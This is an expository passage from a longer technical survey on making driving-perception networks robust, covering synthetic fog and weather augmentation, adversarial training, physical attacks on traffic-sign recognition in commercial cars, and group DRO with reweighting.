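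I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

where J is the pixel in the clear image, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. The share of light that gets through, t, falls to 5% at a distance of about 3/β, which is the definition of visibility. For a visibility of 150 metres, β is 0.02. A car 50 metres away then keeps 37% of its contrast, and one at 100 metres keeps 14%.

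Their software estimates distances from a single camera image. It sets the fog's brightness from the most distant pixels, within a range measured on more than 2,000 photographs of real fog. The boxes around cars and people carry over from the clear image, so nobody has to label the foggy one.

Mohamed and Huang added fog to 270,000 clear daytime images from Waymo's public dataset and trained detectors on them. Detectors trained on 75% of the images, with visibility varied from 50 to 300 metres, performed about as well as detectors trained on all of them with visibility fixed at 150 metres, so varying the fog made up for using a quarter fewer images.

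The gain in real fog was small. Mohamed and Huang fine-tuned the detectors trained on synthetic fog on real foggy images, then compared them with a detector that had not been trained on synthetic fog. With the usual learning rate, training on synthetic fog made the result worse, because the detector still relied on patterns specific to the rendered images. With a learning rate ten times as high, it improved mean average precision by up to 0.0117, about 1 percentage point. They ran this part with only one random seed, so such a small difference may be due to chance.

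No short formula captures how night, rain and snow change a scene. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) compares two ways of imitating these changes. The first applies simple filters. The night filter reduces brightness, weakens colours, shifts them away from blue and darkens the mid-tones, but it adds no headlights or street lamps. The second trains a generative network on pairs of images from a driving simulator, each showing the same scene in clear and bad weather, and then uses the network to convert real clear-weather photographs.

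They fine-tuned a segmentation network on clear images from ACDC, the Swiss dataset, plus one of three additions: filtered images, both filtered and generated images, or real images taken in bad conditions. The table shows the overlap scores (mIoU).

| Added to clear images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| Filtered images | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
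| Filtered and generated images | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Real images of bad conditions | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 |

The generated images gave almost no benefit beyond that of the filters in bad conditions. Their only obvious benefit was in clear weather, which they were not generated to address.

A realistic image is not necessarily a useful training image. Siedel and colleagues measured their synthetic images with the Fréchet inception distance, a standard score that is lower for more realistic images. On CIFAR-100, the style transfer settings that gave the best accuracy raised the distance from 3.3 to between 9.6 and 13.1. They suggest that random textures work better than slightly wrong ones because the network learns from the shapes.

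### Alterations that change what a sign means

All of these methods assume that the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged, or changes it in a known way. Zhang and colleagues point out that choosing suitable alterations takes expert knowledge of the data. They give mirroring as a common example for photographs. Mirroring is harmless for cats and birds, but it turns a "keep right" sign into a "keep left" sign.

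Suppose that a dataset contains nine "keep right" signs for each "keep left" sign, and that the software mirrors half of all images but keeps their labels. Of the images whose arrow now points left, 90% are mirrored "keep right" signs that are still labelled "keep right". Of the images whose arrow points right, 90% are also labelled "keep right". The best model for this training set therefore predicts "keep right" every time and misclassifies every "keep left" sign. A larger dataset would not help, because mirroring would still give half of the images the wrong label.

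The engineer can either exclude such signs from mirroring or mirror them and swap their labels. Swapping gives the rare class many extra examples without further data collection. A mirrored speed limit has no correct label, because no real sign shows a backwards 50. Rotation can also change a sign's meaning. A tilt of a few degrees only imitates a bent pole, but a quarter turn makes an "ahead only" arrow point to the right.

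A sign's meaning also depends on its colour. In much of Europe, a number in a red ring is a maximum speed, while a white number on a blue disc is a minimum speed. In the United States, warning signs are usually yellow, but those at roadworks are orange. In an appendix to *AugMix*, Hendrycks and colleagues show a bird that appears to change species when its colours are swapped. Randomly recolouring signs would teach the network to ignore a core feature. Small changes in hue and brightness are safer because they imitate faded paint and evening light.

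Heavy blur removes information from an image. It can make a speed-limit sign's digits unreadable while the ring stays visible, and a training label of "50" then forces the network to guess or memorise the image. One solution is to make the label less certain as the augmentation gets stronger. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) tests this with curves based partly on studies of human vision, although the benefit shrinks when several augmentations are combined. An uncertain answer is useful to a car because the next image of the sign may be sharper.

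Rendered fog can create the same problem. At a visibility of 50 metres, only 0.25% of the light from a car 100 metres away gets through, but the car's bounding box stays in the training data. The detector then learns to report cars that are not visible in the image.

### Where the gains stop

An engineer cannot foresee every condition, so it matters whether training on one corruption helps with others. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that it helps mainly when the two look alike. In one test, training on shifted and rotated copies of images helped networks cope with motion blur, but training on colour changes did not. None of the training images was deliberately blurred, but overlaying several shifted copies of a picture produces something very similar to a blur.

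To measure this similarity, they recorded how each augmentation and corruption changes a trained network's internal features, then took the distance between each corruption and the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. Across 512 combinations of basic operations, a shorter distance was associated with lower error for most of the 15 standard corruptions.

They used the closest sample because a few similar training images are enough to keep error low. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values, its error on noisy images stayed low until almost none of the training images were noisy. Using a broad mix of alterations therefore takes away little of the benefit of each one, and makes it more likely that one of them resembles the next unexpected condition.

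Mintun and colleagues then built a new test from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C but equally hard for an ordinary network. The table shows ResNet-50's error on both tests.

| Added to training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

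Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, lowered the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by 1.1 points on the new test. AugMix kept more than half of its ImageNet-C gain on the new test. In the newer TinyImageNet results, AugMix again gained less on dissimilar corruptions (3 points) than on standard ones (11 points). Mixup and CutMix, which do not imitate any corruption, gained slightly more on the dissimilar ones.

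In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) tested augmentation on corruptions, which alter the pixels but not the objects, and on changes to the objects themselves. One of their test sets contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects with unfamiliar textures. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through a damaged neural network, lowered the error on this set from 63.9% to 53.2%. The methods that helped with artificial blur also helped with 1,000 photographs that had real blur.

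Geographic change was different. The networks had to name the type of business from a street-level photograph of its front. They trained on 200,000 images from the United States, Mexico and Canada, and each test set changed one thing:

| Added to training | Same conditions | Older camera | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.2% | 28.6% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 55.4% |
| Style transfer | 29.9% | 31.3% | 59.3% |
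| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 59.1% |

The error doubled on images from France, and no augmentation made much difference. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the different architecture and shopfront designs, which no filter can produce from a photo of an American street. They found no method that consistently improved robustness. These networks are old, but the same limit applies to any augmentation that only alters existing images. For example, darkening and rotating images of German signs will not produce Japanese ones.

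Liu and colleagues found a similar contrast. In land-use classification from satellite images, augmentation left accuracy in the worst region at 34.8%. In tumour detection on tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data, it raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, although individual runs varied by about 7 points. Hospitals differ in how they prepare and scan slides, which changes colour and texture, whereas satellite images from different regions also differ in content.

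### Collecting the missing images

Real images contain details that simple filters leave out. Darkening a photograph imitates much of the effect of night, but adding white flecks does not reproduce a snow-covered road. In a comparison by Shapiro and colleagues, real images improved the segmentation score at night by 4.3 points, and simple filters improved it by 2.8, about two thirds as much. The filters achieved about a quarter of the gain from real images in rain, 15% in snow and none in fog.

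For object detection, the advantage of real images was larger. Average precision in bad conditions was 33.3% with filters, 33.9% with the best generated images and 39.1% with real ones. This gain took few real images, since ACDC has only about 1,000 for each bad condition, including the test images.

Shapiro and colleagues also added real training images of one condition at a time. Precision at night was 24.5% after training on real night images, but only 21.5% to 21.8% after training on fog, rain or snow. Generated night images gave 21.3%, no better than real images of other conditions. In fog, however, precision was higher after training on snow (51.4%) than after training on fog (44.6%). The best training images for a condition are therefore not always images of that condition, so engineers have to test which work best.

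Filters cost almost nothing because the software applies them during training and the original labels still apply. Real images require drivers, cameras, suitable weather and people to label them. Shapiro and colleagues call this work costly and unsafe in bad weather but give no figure, so the gain per euro is unknown. Real foggy images also contain fewer objects to label because, as Mohamed and Huang note, fewer people and vehicles are out in fog. Their 1,140 real foggy images contain only about three labelled objects each.

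Collecting data is manageable for common conditions such as night and rain, and it is the better choice wherever filters recover little of the gain. Rare events are harder to collect. If a car meets a fire scene hidden by smoke once in a million miles, collecting 1,000 examples takes a billion miles. A hundred test cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need 200 years. Tesla's whole fleet would need about five days at the mileage the company states.

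Even with such a fleet, engineers have to find the 1,000 scenes among a billion miles of video. Cars cannot upload everything, so they send clips only after a trigger such as hard braking or a low confidence score. If the trigger relies on the same network that fails to recognise smoke, it may miss exactly the scenes the engineers need. Drivers and remote staff can report some of these missed scenes.

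Testing also needs rare examples, and these must be separate from the training examples. Showing with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1% of rare scenes requires about 300 independent test scenes with no failures.

Even after smoke scenes are collected, they carry little weight in ERM's average, because 1,000 of them make up only 0.01% of a dataset of ten million images. Repeating each scene 100 times raises their share to about 1%, but a large network may then memorise those particular scenes.

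## Does training on worst-case image changes help?

Data augmentation changes training images at random, whereas adversarial training searches for the change that raises the network's loss the most and trains on the result. Researchers developed adversarial training to defend against attackers, for whom the highest loss matters more than the average. Whether it also helps at night, in fog or in other countries depends on which changes the search is allowed to make.

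Random and worst-case changes of the same size can have very different effects. A simple classifier could tell two signs apart by multiplying each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Each colour value is between 0 and 1, so changing every value by 0.03 is hard to see. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically shifts by about 0.02. If every value with a positive weight goes up and every value with a negative weight goes down, the sum rises by 0.92. A network can therefore classify an image correctly under random noise and still misclassify it when changes of the same size are chosen to cause an error.

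### The search and the update

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

minimise over h: E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P

Here δ is a change to the image and S is the set of permitted changes. Usually S allows each pixel value to change by at most ε. If ε is 0, the objective is the ordinary risk. As in ERM, training replaces the expected value with an average over the training images.

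For each batch of images, training runs an inner search and then an outer update:

1. Start from a random permitted change to each image.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each pixel value, and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring any value that has moved by more than ε back to the limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
4. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels.

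The search is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it increases the loss. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a common choice is a maximum change of ε = 8 and a step size of α = 2. A pixel that starts at its original value of 120 can then reach 128 in four steps. In the remaining steps, its value can fall again if changes to other pixels mean that a darker value would increase the loss more.

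If the maximum loss on an image is low enough, no permitted change can fool the network on that image. But PGD may miss the true maximum, which would make the network look safer than it is. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images with very similar losses, which suggests that much worse changes are at least hard to find with PGD.

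If the search for worst-case changes used in training is too weak, the network can look robust when it is not. In the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a search of one large step. By the end of training, the network classified 94% of test images correctly when they were altered by the same search, compared with 75% of unaltered images. Under a stronger search, it classified none correctly. A network trained with a search of ten small steps classified about 43% correctly under that stronger search.

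### The cost in computation and clean accuracy

Each search step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient. Ordinary training needs one of each per batch, so adding a ten-step search raises the total to eleven, and a one-week training run takes about eleven weeks. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) confirms that training time grows in proportion to the number of steps. Much current research, such as *SORA* (2026), aims to reduce the computation the search needs. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks need much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images.

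Accuracy on unaltered images usually falls as well. A likely reason is that some fine details help predict the label but are easy to reverse with a small change, so the network must learn not to rely on them. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones. On ImageNet with ε = 4, the robust networks correctly classified 50% to 84% of unaltered images and 26% to 64% of attacked images. The ordinary reference network correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered images. The loss on unaltered images was still substantial when the benchmark compared networks of the same design. On handwritten digits, the loss is too small to see because nearly every network scores above 99%.

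Better methods can reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested networks that identify a place from a photograph. On two of them, plain adversarial training reached only 21.7% and 28.7% accuracy under attack when its loss of clean accuracy was limited to 10 points. The paper's new method reached 47.3% and 55.3% while losing less than 5 points. Plain adversarial training eventually reached slightly higher accuracy under attack, but it lost about three times as much clean accuracy. An engineer has to weigh that loss against how often attacks occur, because a car sees far more ordinary signs than tampered ones.

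### Robustness over nearby distributions

Adversarial training is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the highest risk over a set of distributions:

minimise over h: max over Q in D of R_Q(h)

Let D be the set of all distributions made from P by changing each image by at most ε. In the worst of these, each image has undergone the allowed change that most increases the loss. The risk on that distribution is therefore the expected maximum loss, which is the adversarial objective. Group DRO uses a different set, built from labelled groups such as countries.

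Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, limit the average change instead of the change to each image. They measure how far apart two distributions are by the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning the images of one into those of the other. If the cost is the change in brightness, an average limit of 2 levels allows a change of 2 in every image, or of 20 in a tenth of them. To make the search manageable, they replace the limit with a price γ on change:

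minimise over h: E[ max over x̃ of ( ℓ(h(x̃), y) − γ · c(x̃, x) ) ]

where c(x̃, x) is the cost of changing x into x̃. If the loss is smooth and the price is high enough, the inner problem has a single peak, which gradient steps find reliably.

Sinha and colleagues also derive an upper bound, computable from the training data, on the highest risk over these nearby distributions. Unlike the guarantee for ERM, which covers only P, this bound also covers some distribution shifts. The proof holds only for moderate robustness, because a low penalty allows larger changes to the images, and the inner problem may then have many local maxima. For driving, the bound is useful only if the nearby distributions include night or fog.

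### Why fog is not nearby

Adversarial training with ε = 8 lets each pixel change by at most 8 levels, but fog can change it by far more. Suppose a dark car is 100 metres away, visibility is 150 metres, the car's pixels have a value of 40 and the fog has a brightness of 200. Under the fog formula that Mohamed and Huang use, fog raises the car's pixels to about 178, a change of 138 levels.

Raising ε to 138 would not solve the problem. A speed-limit sign might have black digits with a pixel value of 30 on a white background at 220. An ε of 95 already lets the search turn both to 125, which erases the number, and the network would then have to read a speed limit from a blank disc. Fog changes many pixels by a large amount but in a coordinated way, and any per-pixel limit loose enough to allow fog also allows changes that make the sign unreadable.

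Images from a new country, with its own sign designs, are even further from the training images. The scenery behind a sign is a related problem, because changing pixels by 8 levels cannot turn houses into fields. A network that relies on the scenery can therefore have a low adversarial loss, and the training does little to make it rely on the symbol instead.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial training, which trains networks to withstand small pixel changes, made them better at handling noise and many kinds of blur but worse in fog and at low contrast. On the most severe contrast corruption, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.

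The paper explains this in terms of spatial frequency. High frequencies are fine details that vary from one pixel to the next, and low frequencies are broad patterns of light and dark. Noise is strong at high frequencies, so a network that learns to ignore fine detail is robust to it. But that network must rely on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb.

Training on random Gaussian noise has a similar effect. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), it lowered accuracy in the heaviest artificial fog on ImageNet from 51.0% to 39.6%. When the foggy images were saved in compressed form before the test, accuracy was 42.9% without noise training and 40.3% with it. The size of the harm therefore depends partly on how the images are stored.

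Other evidence favours adversarial training. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) used a much smaller limit on the total change to an image. With this limit, adversarial training beat ordinary training on each broad type of corruption, including weather, and gave robustness to changes well beyond the limit. Fog and contrast were again exceptions, as every method tested lowered accuracy on them. A small limit is therefore a reasonable choice against noise and blur, but protects poorly against fog. A 2025 survey, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, also reports that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on some out-of-distribution datasets.

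### Searching over natural variation

If a limit on pixel changes describes the wrong set, one can search over a better one. Robey replaces the added noise δ with a model G that alters the image in a natural way:

minimise over h: E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(h(G(x, δ)), y) ]

Here δ is a short list of numbers, often just two, that controls a property such as brightness or the amount of snow. The search covers the possible settings in Δ, and G must not change the sign's meaning.

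For some changes, such as rotation, G is a known formula. For changes in weather and light, Robey trains a generative network on two collections of images, such as dark and bright ones. The images don't need labels, and the two collections don't need to show the same scenes. The network learns to separate an image's content from its conditions, so it can generate images of the same sign under different conditions.

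In one experiment, small convolutional networks learned the ten most common sign types in GTSRB from dark images and then had to classify bright ones. In the text, Robey puts the accuracy of the two baselines at around 50% and the gain from the new methods at 10 to 20 points. The accompanying table gives higher baselines and somewhat smaller gains:

| Training method | Accuracy on bright signs |
|---|---|
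| Ordinary training | 65.0% |
| Adversarial training on pixels | 67.6% |
| Gradient search over learned brightness | 74.8% |
| One random brightness setting | 78.5% |
| Worst of ten random settings | 79.1% |
| Five random settings, all used | 82.0% |

Adversarial training on pixels barely helped, whereas training on learned brightness changes raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points over ordinary training. This gain comes mainly from the learned model of brightness, used as a kind of augmentation, rather than from the worst-case search. Training on five random settings without any search did best. Robey found the same pattern in many of the other experiments and suggests that variety may matter more than difficulty. In one test on house numbers, the gradient search reached only 19.3% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for ordinary training.

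The comparison on GTSRB also favours the new methods, since the generative network was trained on bright images and the baselines were not. Two other experiments avoid this problem. In one, Robey used the brightness model learned on GTSRB to train networks on daytime images from CURE-TSR, the collection of traffic signs in challenging conditions. On dark CURE-TSR images, accuracy was 73.0% with one random brightness setting per image, compared with 47.6% for ordinary training and 43.6% for adversarial training on pixels.

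In the other, all networks trained on the same images with no snow or light snow, and the tests used heavier snow. From the lightest to the heaviest test level, the baselines lost nearly 40 points and the new methods 20 to 25. The gain in rain was modest. This is good evidence that a learned model of one condition can help with a stronger form of that condition. The engineer still needs to know which condition to model and to have images of it. The quality of the generative network also matters. When Robey stopped its training after ten steps, it produced random noise and gave almost no benefit.

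### Tampered signs and commercial cars

Researchers have shown that attackers can use printed stickers or patterns to make a network miss a traffic sign, misread it, or report one that does not exist. A sticker changes a small area by a large amount, so it falls outside the limit on pixel changes that adversarial training usually assumes. Most demonstrations used academic networks, which left open whether the attacks work on real cars.

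Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent vehicle models from leading brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks designed to hide a sign, and prepared each against two academic networks because the cars' own software is secret. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign type. They ran each combination three times.

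In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on networks other than the one they were designed for. The other two combinations involved the same car, which failed to recognise the stop sign in all three runs under two of the six attack set-ups but always recognised the speed limit.

Three runs are too few to measure the risk in any one combination. An attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs in about 6% of tests. The cars also drove at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. Still, the low overall rate shows that success against an academic network does not reliably predict success against a car. It does not show that adversarial training protected the cars, because only the manufacturers know how they trained the software.

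### How memory changes the result

Wang and colleagues found a possible explanation in how cars store detected signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there, and deleted it from memory only after passing its position.

With such a memory, a hidden sign must stay hidden during the whole approach, because one clear detection is enough for the car to remember it. A fake sign only has to succeed once. Divide the approach into m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let f be the chance that an attack succeeds in any one stretch. If the stretches are independent, then

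chance of hiding a real sign = fᵐ

chance of showing a fake sign = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

For f = 0.5 and m = 5, the chance of hiding a sign is 3% and the chance of showing a fake one is 97%. An evaluation that averages over single images would give both attacks a 50% success rate.

Wang and colleagues used a version of this formula to recalculate the success rates of the three published attacks on six academic networks the attacks were not designed for. On average, the attacks hid the sign in 39.1% of images, but their estimated success rate against a car with memory was 12.6%.

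The formula probably exaggerates the effect, because the stretches are not independent. The sticker and the network stay the same throughout the approach, so an attack that works at 20 metres is more likely to work at 15. If the attack always worked in either every stretch or none, both chances would stay at 50%. The road tests also point to other causes. The only car without a memory resisted every attack, and the car whose stop-sign recognition failed had one.

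The prediction about fake signs fits a later result better. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested printed patterns on two commercial cars, and the cars detected a sign that was not there in 97% of runs. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% took the pattern for a real sign. This attack was new and stronger, so memory may not explain all of its success. But the result shows that the low success rate of earlier attacks is no reason to consider commercial cars safe.

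Memory can also help or hurt when there is no attacker. With it, a car in patchy fog needs only one clear view of a speed limit sign, but it may keep a single misreading until it has passed the sign.

### Defences that help against one attack and hurt against another

Adversarial training needs attacked images, and each new kind of attack may require more of them. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose LAMDA, which uses only ordinary images. A vision-language model first describes each type of sign, for example as a white disc with a red border and the number 50. During training, an extra loss pulls the network's internal representation of a sign towards the description of the correct type. A second loss uses the similarity between the names of sign types to penalise confusing two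 speed limits less than confusing a speed limit with a stop sign. The trained network no longer needs the text and runs as fast as before.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested four networks on German and American signs under three kinds of attack: shadows, projected or reflected light, and printed patches. The table shows accuracy on the German signs with ordinary training and with LAMDA.

| Network | No attack | Shadows | Natural light | Patches |
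|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% → 99.99% | 61.4% → 73.9% | 75.8% → 79.4% | 50.4% → 54.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1% → 99.99% | 56.7% → 65.9% | 73.8% → 76.1% | 55.3% → 60.4% |
| Swin-T | 99.5% → 99.99% | 71.1% → 74.4% | 75.6% → 76.6% | 66.9% → 69.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0% → 99.99% | 68.1% → 76.3% | 71.1% → 75.4% | 58.9% → 60.8% |

LAMDA improved accuracy under every attack for every network on both datasets. The largest gain on German signs was 12.5 points, for ResNet-18 under shadows. The largest on American signs was 13.2 points, for ResNet-34 under natural light, where accuracy rose from 42.3% to 55.5%. That network still misread almost half of the attacked signs, which is far from safe.

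Part of the gain may come from weak baselines. The two ResNets with ordinary training scored about 96% on clean German signs, hardly more than the linear classifier in the 2011 competition. Swin-T, which had the best result with ordinary training, gained the least under shadows and natural light. But the content of the descriptions also matters. Replacing them with irrelevant text lowered ResNet-18's accuracy under shadows to 6.4 points below ordinary training.

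Each of the nine other defences in the comparison lowered accuracy in at least one combination of attack, network and dataset. Compressing the image before classification raised ResNet-18's accuracy on German signs by 8.7 points with patches but lowered it by 11.8 under shadows. Reducing the number of brightness levels raised ViT-B/16's accuracy by 9.0 points with patches and lowered it by 4.7 under natural light. Such filters can remove part of a printed pattern, but they also remove details that the network needs when a shadow covers much of the sign. A defence tested against only one attack may therefore leave a car more vulnerable to another.

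The comparison leaves out adversarial training because it covers only methods that train on clean images. All the attacks were designed against other networks, so the results do not show how well LAMDA would perform against an attacker who can study the defended network. In a small test, the four networks each read the same four photographs of a real speed-limit sign with patches on it. They were correct in 12 of 16 readings with LAMDA and 6 of 16 without it, but four photographs of one sign are weak evidence.

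## Does training across labelled groups and environments help?

Adversarial training does little to stop a network from relying on the scenery behind a sign. Most training sets contain some signs in front of unusual scenery, and many record the country, camera or weather of each image. Three methods use these details as group or environment labels. Group DRO minimises the highest average loss of any group. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn features that predict the sign's class equally well in every environment, and V-REx penalises differences in average loss between environments.

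### Minimising the highest group loss

Group DRO is distributionally robust optimisation over a short list of labelled groups:

minimise over h: max over g of R_g(h)

where R_g(h) is the risk of model h on group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied it to large neural networks, with one group for each combination of label and spurious feature. The risk on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. A low worst-group risk therefore protects against any change in how common the groups are.

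In the invented example with two speed limits, the scenery matches the label in 95% of images, and the symbol alone gives the right answer 90% of the time. The four groups are 50 signs and 80 signs, each in front of houses or fields. A rule that follows the scenery is wrong 0% of the time in the two groups with the usual scenery and 100% of the time in the other two, while a rule that follows the symbol is wrong 10% of the time in all four. ERM selects the scenery rule because its average error is lower, at 5% compared with 10%. Group DRO selects the symbol rule because its highest group error is lower, at 10% compared with 100%.

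The worst group can change as the network learns, so the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a group at random, then an image from that group, and compute the loss ℓ on it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to lower the loss on this image, with a step proportional to q_g.

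Suppose the network follows the scenery and the weights start at the groups' shares of the data, so images with unusual scenery have 5% of the weight. With the zero-one loss and η = 0.1, each round draws once from every group and multiplies the weights of the failing groups by 1.105 before rescaling. After eight rounds, the images with unusual scenery have 10.5% of the weight, so the scenery rule's weighted error is also 10.5%, slightly more than the symbol rule's 10%. Once the network follows the symbol, all groups have the same average loss and the weights settle.

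An earlier algorithm trained on the group with the highest loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version shifts weight towards high-loss groups gradually and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

A group that is hard for every model can dominate the objective. If no network can read more than 80% of the signs at night, the daytime error can rise from 1% to 20% without affecting the highest group risk. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes versions of the objective that subtract a baseline from each group's risk to prevent this. The engineer then has to estimate how difficult each group is.

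### Waterbirds and the need for regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test group DRO. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, which leaves only 56 images of waterbirds on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

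The table shows the test accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50 after fine-tuning with each method. The averages weight the groups by their shares of the training data.

| Training settings | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
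| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With standard settings, both networks classified every training image correctly. The loss was then close to zero in every group, so the ERM network had also nearly minimised the worst-group loss that group DRO targets. Its errors appeared only on new images of the rare groups, as one would expect if it had memorised the exceptions. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was still 17 points higher on Waterbirds, although the paper describes the two methods as performing similarly. On CelebA, where the task is to classify celebrities' hair as blond or not and the spurious feature is gender, both scored 41.1% on the worst group.

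Regularisation limits how closely a network can fit its training data. The experiment used either a penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong as usual or a single pass through the data. In both cases the network had to misclassify some training images, and the objective determined which ones. Regularisation alone made ERM's worst-group accuracy much lower. With the strong penalty, worst-group training accuracy was only 35.7% for ERM, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

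Even with the penalty, the group DRO network overfitted the small groups. Accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a tunable constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.06 to the loss for a group of 1,000 images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

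These results depended on tuning the settings on a validation set with group labels and balanced backgrounds. The researchers acknowledge that tuning would be harder if the validation set were as skewed as the training data. Anyone using a driving dataset with 56 examples of a rare condition would have to split them among training, validation and testing.

### Reweighting and last-layer retraining

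Reweighting is a simpler use of the same labels. Training draws images from every group equally often but is otherwise ordinary ERM. In the example with two speed limits, the scenery then matches the label only half the time, so a model that relies on the scenery has an error of 50%, while one that relies on the symbol still has an error of 10%.

Sagawa and colleagues tuned all three methods and compared their worst-group accuracy. In MultiNLI, the third dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never".

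| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, reweighting achieved 86% to 88% of the gain from group DRO. It lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0% to 95.1%, while group DRO lowered it to 93.5%. The gain from reweighting fits the large improvement that Liu and colleagues saw on Waterbirds when they added balanced batches along with augmentation.

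On MultiNLI, reweighting the groups to count equally did worse than ERM. Equal weights work well only if the groups are about equally hard to learn, whereas group DRO adjusts the weights during training. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, some fixed set of group weights gives the same model as group DRO, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, such weights may not exist.

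Last-layer retraining takes even less compute. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) propose training a network by ERM as usual, then replacing only its last layer, which turns the features into an answer, with one trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. In a ResNet-50 with two classes, the last layer has about 4,000 of the network's roughly 24 million weights.

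The method relies on the ERM network having learned the core feature, even if its last layer gives that feature too little weight. Some networks in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR simulations had separate neurons for the core and spurious features, but the infrared tumour networks had learned almost nothing about tissue shape. A new last layer cannot recover information that the features lack. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to spurious features.

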